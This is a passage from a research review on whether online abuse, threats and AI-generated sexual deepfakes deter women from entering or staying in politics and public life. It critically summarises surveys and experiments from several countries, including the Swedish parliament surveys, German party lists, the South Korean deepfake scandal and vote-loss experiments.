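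The attacks in the Italian data were probably much more serious than the average hostile tweet. They come from the yearly reports of Avviso Pubblico, an Italian organisation that records threats and violence against public officials. Its reports contain 4,285 attacks between 2010 and 2021, about one a day in the whole country. Koch's classifier marked almost 800 tweets a day to only 445 candidates as misogynistic.

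### Swedish politicians who stayed but said less

Two Swedish studies asked politicians about both leaving office and self-censorship. The first, *Three Dimensions of Gendered Online Abuse* by Erikson, Håkansson and Josefsson, surveyed members of parliament in January 2016. 287 of the 349 members (82%) answered, so self-selection is a much smaller problem than in the UN Women survey.

More men than women had received a direct threat on social media (78% against 67%), and both had received similar amounts of offensive comment. But 79% of women had received comments about their gender or sexuality at least once, compared with 46% of men. Many women received such comments often, but only one man did.

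Men who had experienced more abuse had thought about resigning more often. On a 0-to-10 scale, men who received offensive comments very often scored 1.9 points higher than men who never did, after allowing for party, age and experience. For women, the difference was 1.0 point and was not statistically significant. Erikson and colleagues suggest that women may expect abuse as part of the job, or that women who reach parliament may be more thick-skinned than the men.

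This explanation may be premature, because the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance. Even if abuse had the same effect on women and men, samples of this size would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The survey therefore doesn't show that men are more easily discouraged, or that women are unaffected.

The difference between women and men was clearer in the interviews. Erikson and colleagues spoke to 48 members, and most of those who felt that abuse limited what they could say online were women. Several avoided writing about migration, sexual violence or gender equality. One said she did not post pictures in which she "could be perceived as provocative", but this offers little protection from a nudification tool, which can work from an official portrait.

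Håkansson had far more data for *The Gendered Representational Costs of Violence against Politicians*. The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention regularly surveys all the country's elected politicians, and more than 60% respond. Håkansson combined three rounds of this survey, with about 22,000 responses, and interviewed 23 women and 23 men. She counts threats and harassment, as well as physical attacks, as violence.

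The survey asked politicians what they had done in the past year because they had experienced violence or worried about it.

| Because of violence or worry about it | Men in parliament | Women in parliament | Men on local councils | Women on local councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered leaving politics | 4.7% | 9.6% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Avoided an issue | 17.5% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 14.8% |

Many more politicians avoided an issue than considered leaving, and the largest gap between women and men was in parliament. Only 1% said they had left politics because of online attacks, with no difference between women and men. That figure may be too low because people who had left were less likely to be surveyed. Even if the survey had reached everyone, counting only resignations would have missed most of the effect.

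These figures depend on politicians knowing their own motives, and the question suggests a motive to them. This may be why Håkansson found that more women than men in parliament said violence had made them think about leaving, while Erikson and colleagues found no clear link between abuse and thoughts of resigning among women. They asked how often members had considered resigning for any reason and compared the answers with how much abuse each member had received. Women may be more likely than men to blame violence for doubts that have several causes. The larger survey may also have detected a real difference that the smaller one missed.

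Almost no politicians reported voting differently because of violence. Politicians kept their views but stopped defending them in public, especially on migration. Feminist issues were the second most avoided topic, and as many men as women described them as dangerous to discuss. Researchers could not detect this change from voting records, and might not detect it from tweet counts.

Some politicians kept silent because they expected to be attacked. One woman had seen other women in politics insulted about their looks and decided that she couldn't face the same, saying "So then I keep silent". Many of Håkansson's examples came from politicians who had not been attacked themselves. Anticipatory deterrence therefore affects people who already hold office as well as those who might seek it.

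Almost half of the women, but none of the men, said without being asked that they had made themselves less visible. One woman had left Twitter because it was too draining, and another had stopped wearing dresses in the parliamentary chamber because of sexual comments. Abuse also took up time that politicians needed for other work. A prominent man spent two days in the middle of an election campaign dealing with hundreds of messages about attacking him and taking his child, so the public heard less from him even though he hadn't chosen to go quiet.

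Håkansson's interviews also suggest that sexual images could harm politicians differently from political threats. Politicians often hid their fear because colleagues expected them to be tough. A threat from neo-Nazis could raise someone's standing, since it suggested they had stood up for something important. One woman mentioned a person whose nude pictures had been shared, and thought that would be harder to talk about. A politician who feels unable to tell colleagues about an attack can't get much support from them, and researchers are less likely to learn why she has gone quiet.

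### Why the studies disagree about leaving office

The studies cover different years and kinds of attack, so they don't all measure the same thing.

| Study | Years covered | Attacks studied |
|---|---|---|
| Erikson and colleagues, Sweden | 2016 to 2019 | Abuse on social media |
| Håkansson, Sweden | Interviews from 2017 to 2020 | Threats, harassment and physical attacks |
| Belschner and Sandberg, Germany | 2021 | Toxic replies on Twitter |
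| Daniele and colleagues, Italy | 2010 to 2021 in the working paper | Threats and violence, online and offline |
| Koch and colleagues, Brazil | 2022 | Misogynistic tweets |
| Jarman, US states | 2015 to 2023 | Hostile tweets |

None of these studies measured synthetic sexual imagery. The classifiers used in Brazil and the United States analyzed only the text of tweets, so they would have missed a fake nude posted without a caption. The most recent data are from about the time AI image generators were becoming popular. We can't assume that a fake nude affects a politician in the same way as an insulting tweet or a threat of violence.

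The seriousness of the attacks could explain why Italian women left and American women stayed. A mayor may be able to ignore strangers on Twitter but not someone who threatens her in her own town. The Swedish interviews fit this explanation. One woman said she gave up for a time after people threatened to kill her children. But the studies also cover different countries and offices, so we can't be sure the type of attack made the difference. Researchers could test this by comparing how the Italian mayors responded to online threats and to attacks in person.

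Jarman's preferred explanation is that politics selects for resilient women. If women know they will face abuse, those who can't tolerate it may never stand, and the ones who reach office will be unusually tough. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men are considering a political career, and that heavy abuse would make 30 of each leave. Only the women expect the abuse, so 25 of those 30 women never stand, while all 100 men do. If everyone in office then suffers heavy abuse, 5 of the 75 women leave (7%), compared with 30 of the 100 men (30%). The women appear much more resilient, even though politics has lost 30 of each.

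This explanation is plausible, but Jarman's data cover only people who reached office, so they can't show whether anyone stayed away. Women might also stay for other reasons, such as support from colleagues or a belief that leaving would reward the attackers. Nor can selection easily explain why the two countries differ. Italy's women mayors had also chosen to enter politics, and many must have expected hostility, yet attacks still made them less likely to run again. They may have been prepared for insults but not for threats of violence.

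Comparing women who entered politics at different times could test the selection theory. Those first elected before online abuse became common could not have considered it when deciding to stand. If the theory is right, abuse should drive out more of them than of later entrants of the same age and seniority. Jarman's data already include the year each legislator first won an election.

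## Does hearing about the danger stop people from entering politics?

In most experiments, learning about attacks on politicians has not made people less willing to stand for office themselves. It has a clearer effect on whether they would encourage someone else to stand, and it may also deter women who already have little interest in politics.

If only women who can tolerate hostility enter politics, as Jarman suggests, researchers have to find the others before they decide to stay away.

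### Party lists in 2,079 German municipalities

Alizade and colleagues studied whether women were missing from party lists in five German states with 23 million inhabitants. They collected 4,886 lists from two successive rounds of council elections and calculated how much women's share of candidates had changed in each municipality. They used federal police records to count the politically motivated crimes in each municipality in the 12 months before an election.

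Local lists suit this question because parties struggle to fill them. About 68% of lists were shorter than the longest list any party had fielded in the same place. Party organisers depend on volunteers and have little reason to turn a woman away, so a fall in the share of women on the lists should mostly reflect women's own decisions.

The researchers used three measures of crime, from broadest to narrowest: any political crime, including the destruction of election posters; attacks on politicians; and only serious physical or psychological abuse. For each, they tested both whether any such crime had happened and how many had, which gave six estimates. Only one showed a fall in women's share of candidates, which dropped by about 1.7 percentage points in municipalities with at least one political crime of any kind, compared with other municipalities. Women's share did not fall as the number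 of crimes rose, and after attacks on politicians, severe or not, it was slightly higher if anything.

On a list of 20 names, 1.7 points is about a third of one woman. Fear is not an obvious explanation for even this small drop, because a severe attack should frighten people more than a torn poster. If vandalism had a larger effect because every resident sees the posters, while few may hear of an assault, municipalities with many such crimes should have lost more women than those with only one, but they did not. With six estimates, there is also up to a one-in-four chance that at least one would look statistically significant by luck.

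This is good evidence that attacks nearby do not drive women off party lists at a higher rate than men. Some people may still have withdrawn, because women's share would stay the same or rise if attacks put off men at the same rate or a higher one. Counting the women and men on each list separately would reveal such losses, especially where parties can't find replacements.

### Telling Germans that attacks are rising

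The same researchers ran three online surveys in 2022 with 3,590 people, half of them women. Everyone read a text about what local politicians do and why it matters. A randomly chosen group also read that crimes against these politicians were increasing, and saw a graph of the increase between 2019 and 2021. The text didn't say that women suffered more attacks, partly because Germany had no reliable data on this.

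The main analysis covers people who rated their interest in politics at five or more on a seven-point scale, since they are more likely to stand for office. Both women and men who read the news thought standing was riskier than those who did not read it. The women who read it were still as willing as other women to stand for the local council or take part in local politics, and no less likely to open the page on how to become a candidate. The men who read it were as willing as other men to stand, but less willing to take part in local politics.

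Alizade and colleagues had expected the opposite. Women in the sample were more risk-averse than men (3.21 against 2.91 on a five-point scale), and more of them preferred cooperation to conflict in politics (82% against 70%). But neither trait changed how people responded to the news. The results were also similar among the 844 people with the highest level of interest and the 1,018 who were active in political or social organisations.

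One weakness of the experiment is that people read only a single page. A paragraph and a graph may raise someone's estimate of the danger without making her feel it, which is different from watching a colleague endure months of threats. Even so, the experiment rules out a simple version of the theory, in which women give up their plans when they discover that politics is more dangerous than they thought.

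### Why women with little interest in politics matter

The third survey also included people with little interest in politics, and the news may have put off the women among them. Their ambition fell compared with that of women who were interested in politics. The difference in willingness to take part in local politics was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. More and less interested men showed no such difference. This result comes from only one of three surveys and compares small groups, so it needs further study before it can be relied on.

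If hearing about the danger did deter people from entering politics, it would matter because few candidates start out interested in politics. Many German councillors stand after someone they know asks them to. A woman who ignores politics at 20 may join a campaign about her child's school at 35 and be asked to stand at 40. If she had already decided that politics was too dangerous, she might never join the campaign. Alizade and colleagues call this a pipeline problem.

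Deterring women who are not interested in politics could substantially reduce the number of candidates, even if each of these women is unlikely to stand. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 200 are interested in politics and 800 are not. Without any threat, 10% of the interested women and 1% of the others would eventually stand, giving 20 and 8 candidates. If fear halves the rate among the uninterested women and doesn't affect the others, 4 of the 28 candidates are lost, or 14%. An experiment on only the 200 interested women would correctly find no deterrence among them but would miss all four lost candidates.

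### Most Americans overestimate the risk

Bondeli instead measured whether people became keener on politics after learning that it was safer than they had thought. He recruited 4,582 respondents through the survey platform Prolific in October 2023.

Many people were already afraid. When asked what would matter in deciding whether to run for office, 49% rated safety as very or extremely important, slightly more than gave that rating to a lack of time or interest. Only money and privacy ranked higher, at 63% each. In their written answers, people often linked privacy to safety. They expected politics to expose their families to scrutiny, and that scrutiny to attract aggression. A 48-year-old woman wrote that "it's very dangerous for a woman to be in office".

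Bondeli then asked how many local politicians out of ten had received death threats against themselves or their families. A 2021 survey of US mayors put the figure at about two. The average guess was just under four, and more than three in four people guessed too high. Women guessed 0.84 higher than men on average, and the gap barely changed when he allowed for party, age, education and news habits. People who were not white guessed 0.90 higher than white people, and queer people 0.71 higher than straight people.

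The "three in four" figure may overstate how mistaken the public is. The most common guess was three, only one above the benchmark, and the benchmark is approximate because it describes mayors in 2021, while the question was about all local politicians in 2023. If the true figure had risen to three by then, everyone who guessed three was right. The difference between women and men doesn't depend on the benchmark, because both groups answered the same question. The study also doesn't show that women overestimate their own danger, since they may have been thinking of women politicians, who could face more threats than average.

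### Reassurance changed support for others more than personal ambition

Half the respondents, chosen at random, watched a video giving the figure of two in ten. Among the 3,499 people who had guessed too high, the video raised willingness to run by 0.018 points on a four-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.042, so the true effect could be zero. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the 0.19-point gap between women and men. The estimate was 0.030 for women and 0.004 for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

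The video had a clearer effect on support for someone else's candidacy. Bondeli asked people whether they would support a friend or other close contact who wanted to run, and randomly gave the imagined candidate a woman's or a man's name. Support was 0.137 points higher on a five-point scale among people who had seen the video. This is only about 3% of the scale's length, but almost six times the effect on people's own ambition, measured the same way.

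The video increased support for a woman candidate by 0.178 points and for a man by 0.097. Bondeli concludes from this that reassurance helps women nearly twice as much. But the difference of 0.081 has a standard error of 0.045, so it is not statistically significant at the 5% level. We can be confident that the video increased support for both women and men, but much less confident that it did more for women.

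"Increased" also needs qualifying, because the video mostly prevented a decline in support. Bondeli asked about support twice, and between the two answers it fell by 0.157 points among people who did not see the video and by only 0.020 among those who did. The decline may have happened because the survey's many questions about death threats made people more worried about the friend. If so, raising the subject reduced support for the friend, while people's own ambition hardly changed. Bondeli didn't randomise who answered the questions about threats, so the decline could have another cause, such as people answering a repeated question more cautiously.

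Bondeli has since released the study as a preprint with the same main results. The study is better evidence about the effect of reassuring people than of alarming them. Only 445 people had guessed below two and so learned that the risk was higher than they had thought, which is too few to measure how bad news affects ambition.

### How friends and family can pass on the fear

Most candidates need other people to look after children, lend money, knock on doors and put up with the publicity. Earlier research that Bondeli cites found that encouragement from friends and family was strongly associated with political ambition, and that women depended on it more because they did more of the care work at home. A woman who is not afraid herself could therefore decide not to stand because her husband or mother is afraid for her, and a survey of her own fears would not record that deterrence.

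A Danish experiment found a similar effect on advice. For a doctoral dissertation at Aarhus University, *Why women don’t aspire to run for office*, Nielsen (2026) surveyed 3,224 people chosen to resemble the Danish population. Some read a news article in which a politician described the online harassment he or she received, while a control group did not read about harassment. Nielsen then asked everyone how they would advise a friend who was thinking of running.

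Women who had read about harassment shifted 6.6 percentage points towards advising the friend against entering politics, while men's advice didn't change. When people wrote the advice in their own words, the article made women 6.4 points more likely to mention online harassment and men 3.4 points more likely. But the men often mentioned it only to dismiss it. One wrote, "Do it and ignore everyone who's sending hate messages."

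The shift in advice is more informative than the extra mentions, since people who have just read about harassment are bound to have it in mind. But women who read the article found serving on a city council as appealing as other women did, and rated social media comments no higher as a reason against running. That rating had little room to rise, because it already averaged 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 among women in the control group.

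Nielsen also varied whether the messages in the article were sexual and gendered. Readers judged the sexual and gendered messages to be harsher, but these had no stronger effect than other abuse. The messages differed by only a few words, so this is weak evidence of how people would react to a fake nude. It does suggest that abuse can discourage women more than men even when it isn't sexual.

Bondeli's experiment varied the sex of the person seeking support, while Nielsen's compared women and men who were giving advice. If both patterns are real, fear may do the most damage when one woman asks another whether she should stand, but neither study tested that combination. Gráinne Seoige had this kind of conversation in mind when she said that she would now tell a woman not to run.

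### Why interviews find more deterrence than experiments

Other experiments have found little or no deterrence. Pedersen, Thau and Petersen (2025), in *Exposure to online abuse of politicians does not scare citizens away*, showed Danes real insults, sexist remarks and violent threats from Facebook and Twitter, which did not reduce their intention to take part in politics. Vrielink and Van der Pas (2024), in *Part of the Job?*, tested whether abusive or sexist tweets to politicians made people in the UK, especially women, less interested in holding office. According to Nielsen, they found no overall effect.

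Women who are active in politics give a different account when researchers ask them directly. Before her experiment, Nielsen held eight group discussions with 28 young women from Danish youth parties. They described sexual insults online, news coverage of women's clothes and families, and a harsher tone towards women in debates. They did not see parties or voters as clear obstacles, and thought many voters wanted to elect women.

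Most of the women found the barriers discouraging. One said she did not want strangers to call her names and "would rather keep my opinions to myself". Several preferred working behind the scenes, where they could influence a campaign while somebody else took the blame. Membership figures and surveys of political participation would not show the loss of these women as candidates, because they still contribute work and ideas to the party.

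Others said the barriers did not affect them, or made them angry enough to want to prove people wrong. These women described themselves as tougher than average and worried that the same treatment would put other women off. They may be right, or they may be underestimating other women, as people who consider themselves resilient can do. The discussions can't show which.

Some of the gap may arise because people misjudge their own motives, but the experiments have a problem too. Nearly 60% of respondents in one Danish sample had no political ambition, so a frightening article couldn't lower theirs. Nielsen asked about advice to a friend because of this floor effect. It can't explain why Bondeli found only a weak effect on personal ambition, because his video should have raised ambition, and people at the bottom of a scale have plenty of room to move up. That effect was probably weak because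 most people don't want to be politicians, however safe the job is.

The political scientists van Dijk and van Lit, in *What political violence does to citizens*, suggest two further reasons. People have already seen so much news about threats that no true control group exists, and one short text can't reproduce the effect of living with such news for years. They acknowledge having no evidence for either.

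The German experiment partly tests the point about old news. Reading about the attacks changed people's estimates of the risk, which suggests that not everybody already knew about them. Alizade and colleagues also looked at people for whom the information seemed to be new and still found no difference between women and men. The point about short texts is harder to dismiss, because a woman might not be discouraged by one article but become discouraged after reading a hundred.

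### When a threat makes women want to run

Some threats raise political ambition. Record numbers of women ran for the US Congress in 1992, after an all-male Senate committee questioned Anita Hill about her claims of sexual harassment, and again in 2018, after Donald Trump's election. In *Women Grab Back*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2023) tried to reproduce this response in an experiment.

In a July 2020 experiment, 1,250 Americans read a short news article about a city council that was about to halve its spending on either women's reproductive health clinics or renewable energy. The council had either eight men or four men and four women. When the cut threatened the clinics, women who read about the all-male council were more interested in running for it than women who read about the mixed one, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The all-male council had no such effect when the cut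 threatened renewable energy. Men did not respond to the council's make-up in either case.

General interest in running for office rose by a similar amount. The share of women who clicked on a link about how to run also rose, from 1.5% to 5.8%. With about 150 women in each group, that is roughly two women compared with nine. Two of these three results had a *p*-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The case is stronger than those values suggest because all three measures moved in the same direction and a national survey of 1,500 people in October 2020 showed the same pattern.

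Clayton and colleagues think the article made women feel useful. Women who read about men cutting the clinics were more likely to agree that someone like them could make a difference in politics. The effect appeared among women who opposed restrictions on abortion but not among those who supported them. It also appeared among Black and white women but not Latinas, and the researchers could only guess why.

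This is consistent with the idea that danger deters people. An article about death threats raises the expected loss in Schauer's inequality. An article about men closing women's clinics instead raises *b*, the value of acting, because a woman who wins a seat could vote to keep the clinics open. Winning a seat wouldn't protect her from threats in the same way, because it would make her a more prominent target.

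An attack on a politician may make her supporters fear the same treatment and also feel that they must not let the attackers win. Van Dijk and van Lit found that people became more willing to campaign, donate, protest and post on social media when the victim came from their own party, although they had expected people to withdraw most when the victim resembled them. Standing for office exposes a person much more than those activities do, so anger that leads someone to protest may not lead her to run.

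### Have politically active people already accepted the risk?

The experiments gave different people different information and measured different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | Who took part | What they saw | Their own political plans | Effect on others or on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alizade and colleagues | 3,590 Germans, mostly analysed for high political interest | Attacks on local politicians are rising | No fall in willingness to stand among interested women; possible fall in ambition among others | Higher perceived risk |
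| Bondeli | 4,582 US citizens | About 2 in 10 local politicians receive death threats, fewer than most thought | Slight rise, possibly zero | More support for a friend who runs |
| Nielsen | 3,224 Danes | A politician describes online harassment | Not the focus of the experiment | Women more likely to advise a friend against running |
| Vrielink and Van der Pas | UK citizens | Abusive or sexist tweets to politicians | No overall effect on ambition | Not the focus of the experiment |
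| Clayton and colleagues | 1,250 and 1,500 US citizens | An all-male council may cut women's health clinics | Rise among women | Women felt more able to make a difference |

Bondeli points out that politically active people have probably already taken the unpleasantness of politics into account. Canvassing and arguing online expose them to hostility early on, which could explain some of the null results. The German results fit this account, since interested women recognised the danger and carried on, while the less interested may have withdrawn. The American experiment on health clinics fits it too. Women who firmly identified as Democrats responded less than independents and women who only leaned Democratic, perhaps because they were angry about the issue before they read the article.

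The findings on young Danish women are harder to reconcile with the null result. These women had joined parties, presumably knowing something about the abuse, and many still found it a reason not to stand. Accepting the risks of membership evidently doesn't mean accepting those of candidacy. Earlier Danish research cited by Nielsen found that women drop out more than men between joining a party and becoming a possible candidate. A null result among people with a general interest in politics therefore doesn't settle how a woman will respond when her party asks her to stand.

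None of the experiments in the table tracked whether participants later stood for office. A researcher could do this with a party about to recruit council candidates. A random selection of the people the party approached would receive accurate information about the risks and the available help before deciding. The researcher would then check the party's records to see who agreed to stand. The same study could ask whom each person consulted before deciding, which would test whether fear spreads through friends and family.

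### An experiment with fake sexual images

None of those treatments involved synthetic sexual imagery, but there is anecdotal evidence about the fear of intimate images. Susanna Gibson narrowly lost a race for Virginia's legislature after a Republican operative gave The Washington Post recordings of sexual livestreams of her and her husband. She told The 19th that in the following months she had heard from young women who were discouraged from running by the fear of such images. Her recordings were real, not synthetic, and there is no way to tell how many of the women would otherwise have run.

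A US experiment with 1,904 people used AI-generated images. The preprint *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* describes how participants scrolled through an imitation social media feed containing an explicit, a private or an ordinary picture of an invented politician. The explicit fakes made participants see the politician as less trustworthy and less competent, and less likely to vote for him or her. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the fakes harmed male politicians more than female ones. The researchers found no evidence that seeing the fakes reduced participants' own political ambition.

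That null result is weak evidence. If the researchers divided participants equally among the three kinds of picture and the two sexes of politician, each combination had only about 320 people, women and men together. Detecting even a sizeable fall in something as rare as political ambition takes thousands of participants. Seeing a fake of a stranger is also different from realising that anyone could make one of you. Participants who had never thought of standing had no plans to give up, and those who had might have worried more about the lost votes, which the feed didn't show them.

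## How much deterrence comes from synthetic imagery itself?

Researchers do not yet know how much synthetic imagery itself deters people from public life. Many women were already holding back from public life before AI tools let anyone turn a portrait into a fake nude, and few studies separate the fear of such images from the fear of insults and threats. The clearest sign of an effect specific to synthetic imagery comes from South Korea, where women and teachers removed or withheld photographs of themselves in 2024, though this is a much smaller step than giving up a public role.

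### Women censored themselves before image generators existed

In 2018, years before AI image generators became popular, Amnesty International published *Toxic Twitter*, which included a poll of women in eight countries. Of those who had experienced abuse or harassment online, 32% had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. The figure was 31% in the UK and 35% in the US. Depending on the country, 63% to 83% of the women who had been abused or harassed had changed how they used social media, for example by tightening their privacy settings.

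Some of the women Amnesty International interviewed described a calculation much like Schauer's. The American writer Sally Kohn said she sometimes thought of a tweet and then decided "it's not worth the trolls". Expecting abuse was also a deterrent. A 19-year-old British woman with few followers said that whenever she tweeted anything feminist, she expected death threats if it became popular.

The nine-point gap between this baseline and the UN Women result for 2025, in which 41% of women said they censored themselves on social media, can't be attributed to AI alone. Amnesty's figure describes women in general who had suffered abuse, while UN Women surveyed journalists, activists and writers, not all of whom had been abused. Giving up certain issues is also narrower than self-censorship. Even if the two surveys had matched, the difference would include the effects of everything else that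 changed in those years, such as new owners and rules at the social networks.

Better data might still not give a single answer, because two kinds of abuse can deter the same woman. In an invented example, 170 of 1,000 women considering a public role decide against it.

| What would be enough to deter her | Women |
|---|---|
| Ordinary abuse, but not synthetic imagery | 110 |
| Synthetic imagery, but not ordinary abuse | 20 |
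| Either one alone | 40 |

If nobody could make synthetic images, only 20 of the deterred women, or 12%, would enter public life. If ordinary abuse disappeared but the images remained, 60 of them, or 35%, would still stay away. Either figure could be called the share due to synthetic imagery, but a government deciding whether to ban nudification tools needs the first, because ordinary abuse will continue after a ban. Some women may also be able to bear either kind of abuse alone but not both, and removing either kind would be enough for all of them to enter public life.

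### Who is afraid of being deepfaked?

*Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024, with a sample matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. It asked how fearful people were of personally becoming the target of each of three kinds of deepfake. The possible answers were not at all, not very, somewhat and very fearful, and the table shows the share who chose either of the last two.

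| Type of deepfake | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A scam that imitates them to get money from friends or family | 67.2% | 53.8% |
| Another harmful fake, such as a recording of them saying something offensive | 54.8% | 45.3% |
| Deepfake pornography | 33.2% | 18.2% |

Sippy and colleagues write that women were 127.4% more likely than men to fear deepfake pornography, but that figure compares odds. In terms of probability, women were about 82% more likely to be afraid.

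The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on AI risks, cites this survey and notes that its sample was limited and not globally representative. The sample was large enough to establish a difference between British women and men, since the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. A bigger limitation is that the questions on fear did not cover what people had done because of it. They also left out fear of ordinary abuse, so we can't tell whether that or synthetic imagery worried women more.

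Women feared scams about twice as often as they feared deepfake pornography, but this doesn't mean they thought a scam would be worse. When a woman is asked how fearful she is, she has to combine how likely the event seems with how bad it would be, so she could answer "not very" about something she considers unlikely but devastating. If she decided to run for office, the likelihood would rise and her answer might change. A survey of the general public therefore gives little idea of how afraid potential candidates are.

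### Photographs that disappeared in South Korea

In August 2024, South Korean media reported many cases of men and boys making fake nudes of women they knew. One channel on Telegram reportedly had more than 220,000 members and a program that instantly turned a photograph into a nude. Unconfirmed lists of schools with victims circulated online. Many girls and women hastily removed photos and videos from their accounts, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*. The Korea Times' *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (2024) quotes a 27-year-old woman who had deleted every trace of herself from social media.

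Some photographers who found clients through Instagram gave up income by deleting their posts or making their accounts private to protect their models, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Scared of Deepfakes, Giving Up Earnings*. None of these news reports gives a count of deleted photographs or closed accounts.

A Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations survey of 3,537 teachers, run between 30 September and 9 October, comes closest to measuring deterrence from synthetic imagery. *Nine in 10 teachers fear deepfake abuse from graduation album photos* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that 93.1% worried that someone would misuse their album photograph, and that 20.4% of homeroom teachers were leaving their pictures out. A former headteacher quoted in *In South Korea, online misogyny has a new weapon* (The Star, 2024) said some teachers had caricatures printed instead.

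Most of these teachers were presumably worried about a future attack, because known attacks on teachers were rare. By late August, the education ministry had received 196 reports of sexual deepfakes in schools that year, and only ten involved teachers. Many more cases may have gone unreported, but they are unlikely to explain why nine in ten teachers were worried.

The survey is weaker evidence about pupils. It found that 45.5% of teachers had seen more pupils ask to be left out of the album, but one or two requests in each school could produce that figure. The survey also has no baseline from before the scandal, and teachers had already been steadily withdrawing from the albums, so some of the 20.4% might have left their pictures out anyway. The question about worry covered photo manipulation and breaches of portrait rights as well as deepfakes.

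Even so, the Korean case is unusually useful for isolating the effect of synthetic imagery. A person doesn't need a photograph of a woman to insult or threaten her, so fear of ordinary abuse gives her less reason to delete her selfies. Researchers could separate the two fears by counting the photographs and written posts that the same women published before and after August 2024. If only the photographs fell, the cause was probably fear of synthetic imagery, whereas a fall in both would mean the women were withdrawing more generally. The same comparison would work on X before and after the Grok episode.

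A teacher who is missing from the album still teaches, and a woman may take down her selfies so that she can keep writing. Candidates have less freedom to withdraw their pictures, because parties print their faces on posters and leaflets. A woman who feels unable to have her picture online at all may be unable to stand for office, but the Korean evidence doesn't show how many women feel that way.

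The scandal also brought people into public life. Thousands of young women joined protests to demand tougher action, ABC News reported. In a Korea Women's Development Institute survey of 1,500 university students, 31.4% of women said that deepfake cases on campus had made them anxious and afraid, but 56.3% said they felt anger and shock, according to The Asia Business Daily's *1 in 5 Male University Students Who Created Deepfakes*. Among men, 9.9% felt afraid, and 42.7% said the cases were shocking but had no direct connection to them. Counting only deleted photographs would therefore give too bleak a picture of how women responded.

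### When other people push a woman out

Sexual images can also end a woman's public role without her choosing to withdraw. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45. They describe a 23-year-old student, whom they call Riya, who was outspoken and active in several voluntary organisations at her university. Some fellow students circulated sexually explicit images with her face in them. The images soon reached her friends and relatives, and she came under pressure to resign from every organisation she belonged to. Her mother told her to give up her studies and leave the campus.

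Riya wanted legal help but doubted that the police could find those responsible, and she feared that a complaint would attract the media and provoke retaliation. Her silence about the crime is a chilling effect in the usual sense. The pressure to resign is different, because it came from people around her who treated the images as her disgrace. An insulting message would probably not have led to that pressure, since it reveals nothing about the person who receives it. A sexual image seems to reveal something about the person it shows, and the women told Sultana and colleagues that they most feared a fake would spread quickly and people would accept it as evidence.

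Proving that an image is fake may not help the woman it shows. Several women said people would forgive a man for appearing in such an image but judge a woman harshly. According to Sultana and colleagues, people blamed women even when they knew the content was fake. One participant said police officers ask victims why they shared their photographs.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Sultana and colleagues don't identify the software behind Riya's images. One of their participants, who had travelled around Bangladesh for an NGO, said people there had for years been manipulating pictures to harm others. A classmate with ordinary editing software could have done the same to Riya, but generative AI lets more classmates do it.

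The interviews also include women who carried on. Some had restricted who could see their posts or had stopped sharing pictures that identified them. But one, who often travelled abroad and posted photographs for her followers, said "I cannot stop doing what I love". Because the interviews covered just fifteen women, recruited partly through one another, they can't show which response is more common.

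In another set of interviews, published as *There is nothing fake about the harm*, victims said they stayed afraid because they could never be sure an image was gone. One pointed out that somebody might have saved it in a private album. This may be why a fake image affects people for longer than an insult does, although a real intimate picture shared without consent is just as permanent.

### Do fake images cost politicians votes?

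The fear of losing votes has some basis. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, the US experiment on invented politicians, found that explicit fakes made people less willing to vote for the person depicted. The fakes did more damage to men, which seems odd when women are much more afraid.

But the experiment measured the damage from one image, and women face many more of them than men do. In Shultz's audit of national parliaments in the European Union, women were about 32 times as likely as men to appear in synthetic sexual imagery or to be named beside it. Even if each exposure lost a man twice as many votes as a woman, her expected loss would still be about 16 times his. Politicians also stand to lose more than votes. Seoige, for example, talked much more about shame than about votes.

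The experiment may also exaggerate how many votes a candidate would lose because of a fake image in a real election. Every participant in the explicit group had the image in their feed, while most voters in a real election would never see it. If a fake made each viewer 10 percentage points less likely to support a candidate and 3% of voters saw it, she would lose 0.3 points. That would change the result only in a very close race, unless many more people learned about the image from the news. The participants also knew nothing else about the invented politician, so a single picture could influence them more than it would voters who had followed a politician for years.

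Familiarity doesn't always protect a politician, though. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), researchers in the US and the Netherlands showed people deepfakes of the politicians Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma voicing extreme or contradictory views. Viewers thought less of the politicians even when they correctly suspected the videos were fake, and the damage was worst among the politicians' own supporters, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. These deepfakes were not sexual, so the result may not carry over to fake nudes.

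*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) helps to separate the effect of AI from that of fakery in general. Dan showed 2,085 people false reports that an innocent politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Some reports were deepfakes, some were "cheapfakes" made by conventional video editing, and some were only text. Both kinds of video substantially damaged the politician's reputation and lowered people's intention to vote for him or her, with no difference between deepfakes and cheapfakes. The text-only reports did not have these effects.

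If that is also true of sexual images, generative AI adds little to *L*, the loss from any one fake, in Schauer's inequality, and mainly affects *p*, the chance of being attacked. Surveys and experiments that only describe how awful deepfakes are would then miss generative AI's main effect.

Dan also found that a journalist's fact check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. This fits with the experiments on Pelosi and Buma, since a vague suspicion that a video is fake is weaker than a clear statement that the politician did nothing wrong. But a fact check may do less for someone depicted in a fake nude, because the image can humiliate her even if it doesn't contain a claim that a journalist could refute, as a video about a scandal does. Publishing a correction also tells more people that the image exists, which was the risk Seoige faced when she decided to keep quiet.

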